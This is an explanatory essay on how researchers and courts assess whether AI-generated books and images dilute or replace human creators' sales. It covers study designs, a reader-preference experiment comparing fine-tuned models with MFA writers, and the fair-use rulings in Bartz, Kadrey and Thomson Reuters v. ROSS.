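Researchers can compare genres to see whether human authors lose more where there are more AI books. But people who use AI choose where to publish. If they rush into a genre that was popular last year and is now losing readers, human sales will fall most in that genre even if nobody buys the AI books. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring each genre's exposure by how well AI could already write in it, instead of by how many AI books later appeared.

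The fourth approach follows the same creators over time, so changes in who is being counted can't explain the results. It needs to include creators who quit, since the average income of those who stay can hold steady while the group's total income falls. Authors' sales also change with age and reputation, so the best comparison is with authors who were at the same stage of their careers before generative AI.

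The main studies use these approaches in different combinations:

| Study | Comparison | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel, ebooks | AI books and other books, including by the same author | The appeal of AI books and their effect on everyone else's |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, novel sales | Human-written novels across years and genres | Dilution, changes in taste and changes in who writes without AI |
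| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Markets open and closed to AI images | AI images on sale and pictures buyers made themselves |
| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Illustrators and comic artists around a model's release | Lost viewers and protest, for uploads |
| Lin, DeviantArt | Digital and craft artists, and the same artists on Instagram | Protest and fear of future competition |
| Demirci and colleagues, job posts | More and less exposed work around ChatGPT's release | Substitution and a slump in particular fields |
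| Liu and colleagues, jobs and bids | The same, with bids counted too | Lower pay and fewer completed hires |
| Hui and colleagues, freelancers | The same people before and after a release | Fewer jobs, more bidders and lower prices |
| Zhang and colleagues, art commissions | Character drawings and wallpapers after a leak | Cheaper drawings and simpler ones |

The freelance studies have the best evidence of substitution because they count jobs directly. The stock image study has the best evidence that selling AI-generated works takes customers from human-made ones. None of the ebook studies has a comparison group that AI didn't reach.

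### When the comparison group changes too

A comparison group is supposed to show what would have happened without AI, so it stops being reliable if AI changes it. Suppose sales in the markets open to AI fall from 100 to 75. Some of the displaced sellers move to the closed markets and raise sales there from 100 to 110. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(75 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −35

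The method gives a loss of 35, although the open markets lost only 25. The two groups together fell from 200 to 185, so human creators as a whole lost just 15. Each figure correctly measures something different, but a headline that gave 35 as human creators' total loss would more than double the actual figure.

The method can also underestimate the loss. If AI also reduces the comparison group's sales, say from 100 to 90, the estimated loss is 15 instead of 25. This is a risk whenever researchers compare one kind of writing with another, because chatbots can affect almost every kind of writing to some extent.

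Researchers can look for contamination by checking whether sales in the comparison group jump just as sales in the exposed group drop. They can also repeat the analysis with a comparison group that few sellers or buyers would switch to. Goldberg and Lam's estimate of lost human sales roughly halved when they did something similar.

### Could AI books win readers on merit?

Readers might choose an AI book because they like it better, though dilution is often described as mediocre books winning sales through sheer volume.

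In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this with short passages. They hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the scene's events.

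AI models did the same task in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers and imitated 50 authors. In the second, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books. They left out the passages to be imitated so the model couldn't simply repeat them.

The 28 writers and 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States then read pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Readers chose either the better-written passage or, when also shown the real author's version, the one closer to that author's style.

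The study reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. For example, the general readers' odds ratio of 5.42 for writing quality means that they chose the fine-tuned AI 70 percent of the time, or a little over twice as often as the human. The ratio compares the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the human, which squares the ordinary odds (70 ÷ 30 is 2.33, and 2.33² is about 5.4). Here are all the results as percentages, with the first row converted in the same way:

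| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA readers, style | MFA readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The MFA readers clearly preferred human writing before the researchers fine-tuned the model, but afterward they strongly preferred the AI's writing for style and slightly preferred it for quality. General readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even without fine-tuning. In a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, close to the 57 percent in this study.

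Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw passages into a coherent book, which may be most of the job.

The experiment is good evidence that AI prose can compete on merit, at least over a page or two. It doesn't show that readers would prefer an AI novel to one by Atwood, because the human passages were imitations by other writers, who may write less well in someone else's voice than in their own. Each fine-tuned model also produced only one passage, so the second row is based on 30 pieces of AI writing, and general readers often disagreed about which passage was better.

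Participants in the experiment didn't pay for anything and didn't know which passages were AI-made. Not knowing is less artificial than it sounds, since none of the novels in the Amazon sales study disclosed AI text. But readers who buy books because of the author's name are in a different position from the participants. The experiment also used models from 2024, and current ones may do better without fine-tuning.

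Dilution is also hard to measure because detectors can miss text from fine-tuned models. The detector Pangram recognized 97 percent of the passages that AI wrote from instructions, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. If many self-publishing authors fine-tune models, some of the most appealing AI novels will be in the "no AI text" group. Their sales would count as human sales, and the studies would understate what human authors have lost. If those novels sold badly, however, they would pull the human average down and make the loss look larger.

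### Why courts care

The difference between dilution and substitution could decide lawsuits worth billions of dollars. AI companies copied millions of books to train their models, mostly without permission, and they say this was fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the original's market. The Supreme Court has called the fourth the most important.

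In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office described several ways in which training AI models could harm the market for copyrighted works. A model might reproduce a book closely enough that people read the output instead. Authors might lose licensing fees that AI companies would otherwise have paid. The model's output might also dilute the market without copying any book's text, including by imitating an author's style, which by itself isn't protected by copyright.

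The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory". It argued that the statute refers to the "effect" of the copying on the market and does not limit this to effects from close copies. Meta had told the Office that competition from works "of the same type" was not the kind of harm the law meant. Another company, Scenario, warned that counting competition with a whole class of works as harm could effectively ban the technology.

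The report doesn't bind judges, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution within two days of each other.

### Schoolchildren and the next Agatha Christie

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered whether Anthropic could train its Claude models on books. Law360 reports that he compared the authors' complaint about future competition to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce too many rival books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he refused to count "an explosion of competing works" as harm.

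Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its keeping of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Because the payment was for piracy, it does not measure how many sales anyone lost to AI books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He argued that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that one person can use to generate "countless competing works". He also thought that "indirect substitution is still substitution", so courts can count the loss when a reader buys an AI romance instead of a human one.

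Chhabria expected this loss to vary widely by author and type of work. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but AI-generated mysteries could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides might be easier to replace than novels, since readers care less about who wrote them.

Even so, Chhabria ruled for Meta. The 13 authors, who included the comedian Sarah Silverman, had relied mainly on two other arguments. They said Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert got a model to produce more than 50 words from any of the books. They also said Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria considered this argument circular, because anyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee, so copyright owners would win every case.

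The authors suing Meta didn't mention dilution in their complaint, and their only evidence of it was an expert's brief discussion of articles about AI books on Amazon. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on the authors' sales soon afterward. Because the authors offered no sales evidence, Judge Chhabria decided the fourth fair-use factor in Meta's favor, but he predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

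Alsup is right that readers choosing a different new book is normal competition, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Chhabria is also right that the number of rivals matters, because a loss too small to notice from one book can be serious when it comes from a million. Their underlying disagreement is about whether copyright should protect authors from competition by works that don't copy their text, which can't be resolved with sales figures.

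AI companies point to an older case in which Connectix copied Sony's software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The appeals court treated the program as a "legitimate competitor", so Sony's lost sales didn't rule out fair use. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites the case to argue that not every lost sale counts against fair use. Chhabria answered that Connectix's product didn't benefit from the creative expression in what it copied, whereas AI models write better because they have trained on well-written books.

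### The first appeal

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. ROSS Intelligence had used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to develop an AI search tool for lawyers. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's decision.

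Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and "aspired to be a direct competitor". She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

The Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS is about one product trying to replace another, which is much closer to direct substitution than to dilution. Before the decision, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that ROSS's tool didn't generate text and that legal summaries are less creative than novels. Commentators dispute the ruling's importance for other AI companies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it threatens them,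 while Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court did fair use a disservice.

The next important decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI's training was fair use. In an October brief supporting the copyright owners, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for licensing works to AI companies already exist. If Stein accepts harm to those markets as the relevant harm, he could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether AI books dilute the market.

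### Harm from AI books, or from copying?

Proving that AI books reduced an author's sales doesn't prove that copying books to train the models caused the loss. Chhabria explained that the right comparison is with a world where companies trained AI models without copyrighted books, rather than one without AI models. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired could still write romance novels, though probably worse ones.

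Suppose a novel would sell 1,000 copies if AI couldn't write books, 900 if it competed with AI trained only on works whose copyright had expired, and 830 in competition with today's AI. The author loses 170 sales to AI, but only 70 of those losses come from companies copying copyrighted books. Removing this novel alone from the training data would barely change its sales, because it is one book among millions. Courts instead ask what would happen if copying of this kind became widespread, so the relevant figure is 70.

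Winning a case might not bring back even those 70 sales. Chhabria expected AI companies to pay for licenses if they lost, not to stop using the books. The models would then be just as good, the same AI novels would go on sale, and the author would still sell 830 copies, though the license fee would compensate for the dilution.

Some authors who lose sales to AI books have no copyright claim. If a novel came out after a company finished training its model, the company didn't copy it. AI novels may still take the novel's readers, but as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out, competition without copying isn't infringement.

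Comparing books inside and outside a training dataset is a poor test for dilution, because an AI romance competes with every human romance, whether or not the model was trained on that book. If both groups lost a tenth of their sales, the comparison would show no effect.

Chhabria listed four questions that the authors in his case had failed to answer. The current evidence on books answers them only in part:

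| Chhabria's question | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| Can this company's model produce competing books? | AI in general clearly can, but the sales data don't identify which model wrote a book |
| Do those books compete with the plaintiffs' own? | Yes for self-published genre fiction, but there is little evidence for memoirs or famous novelists |
| How much do they reduce sales, now and in future? | Some human novelists seem to be earning less, but it's unclear how much of that AI caused |
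| How different would the harm be if companies couldn't copy the books? | No sales data, and only indirect evidence from experiments |

Chakrabarty and colleagues present their sales results as relevant to the third question, but they describe their comparisons as "associational", meaning that they show a pattern and not its cause. Goldberg told Waikar that his stock image study suggests AI outputs are substitutes for "the human-created inputs". The study shows that AI images compete with human ones, but not how much worse the AI images would have sold if the models had trained on different pictures.

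The reader experiment comes closest to answering the fourth question. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works raised the AI's success against human writers by a median of 13 percentage points for quality and 34 points for style. This measures what copying one author's books adds to a model already trained on a huge amount of text, probably including many of the same books. The gain from using copyrighted books in that initial training could be larger or smaller.

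The researchers conclude that training a model on one author's collected works to imitate that author shouldn't be fair use, and that general-purpose models have a better claim to fair use. They also think the result casts doubt on Chhabria's view that famous authors are fairly safe. But he meant people who buy a book because Agatha Christie wrote it, and the readers in the experiment chose without seeing authors' names.

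### Records that would settle it

Amazon could answer the question about sales by hiding AI books from a random tenth of its customers for a year, using authors' private declarations and detection software to identify them. Suppose those customers bought an average of 5.0 human-written ebooks each, while everyone else bought 4.6 human-written ebooks and 0.7 AI ones. The AI books would have reduced human authors' sales by 8 percent. Of every seven AI books sold, four would have replaced a human-written book and three would have expanded the market.

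Changes in taste, a weak economy and competition from other human authors would affect both groups of customers equally, so they would cancel out in the comparison. The experiment would miss authors who stop writing because of AI, since they would disappear for both groups, and readers who generate stories at home. To find those losses, researchers would need each author's monthly sales starting several years before ChatGPT. The data would have to list purchases and Kindle Unlimited reading separately and count authors who quit as zero.

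Purchase histories would show where lost readers went. If someone used to buy every book in a human author's series and stopped in 2025, Amazon can see whether they switched to AI novels, switched to other human authors or bought nothing. A switch to AI novels would suggest dilution, and a switch to other human authors would suggest ordinary competition. Readers who bought nothing could have been generating their own stories, grown tired of searching or taken up another hobby, so researchers would have to ask them.

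Studies of freelance work lack data on what clients did instead of posting a job. OpenAI and Upwork, whose employees have already studied the subject together, each hold part of that data. With clients' consent, they could combine their records to check whether a business that stopped hiring copywriters began asking ChatGPT for product descriptions at the same time.

Measuring how much of the harm comes from copying would require an AI company to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes copyrighted books. The company would then use each model to write a set of novels and sell both sets under similar conditions. Comparing sales would show how many more readers the AI novels gained because of the copied books. A pair of small models would be affordable to train, but the difference between them might not be the same for the large models that people actually use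 to write books.
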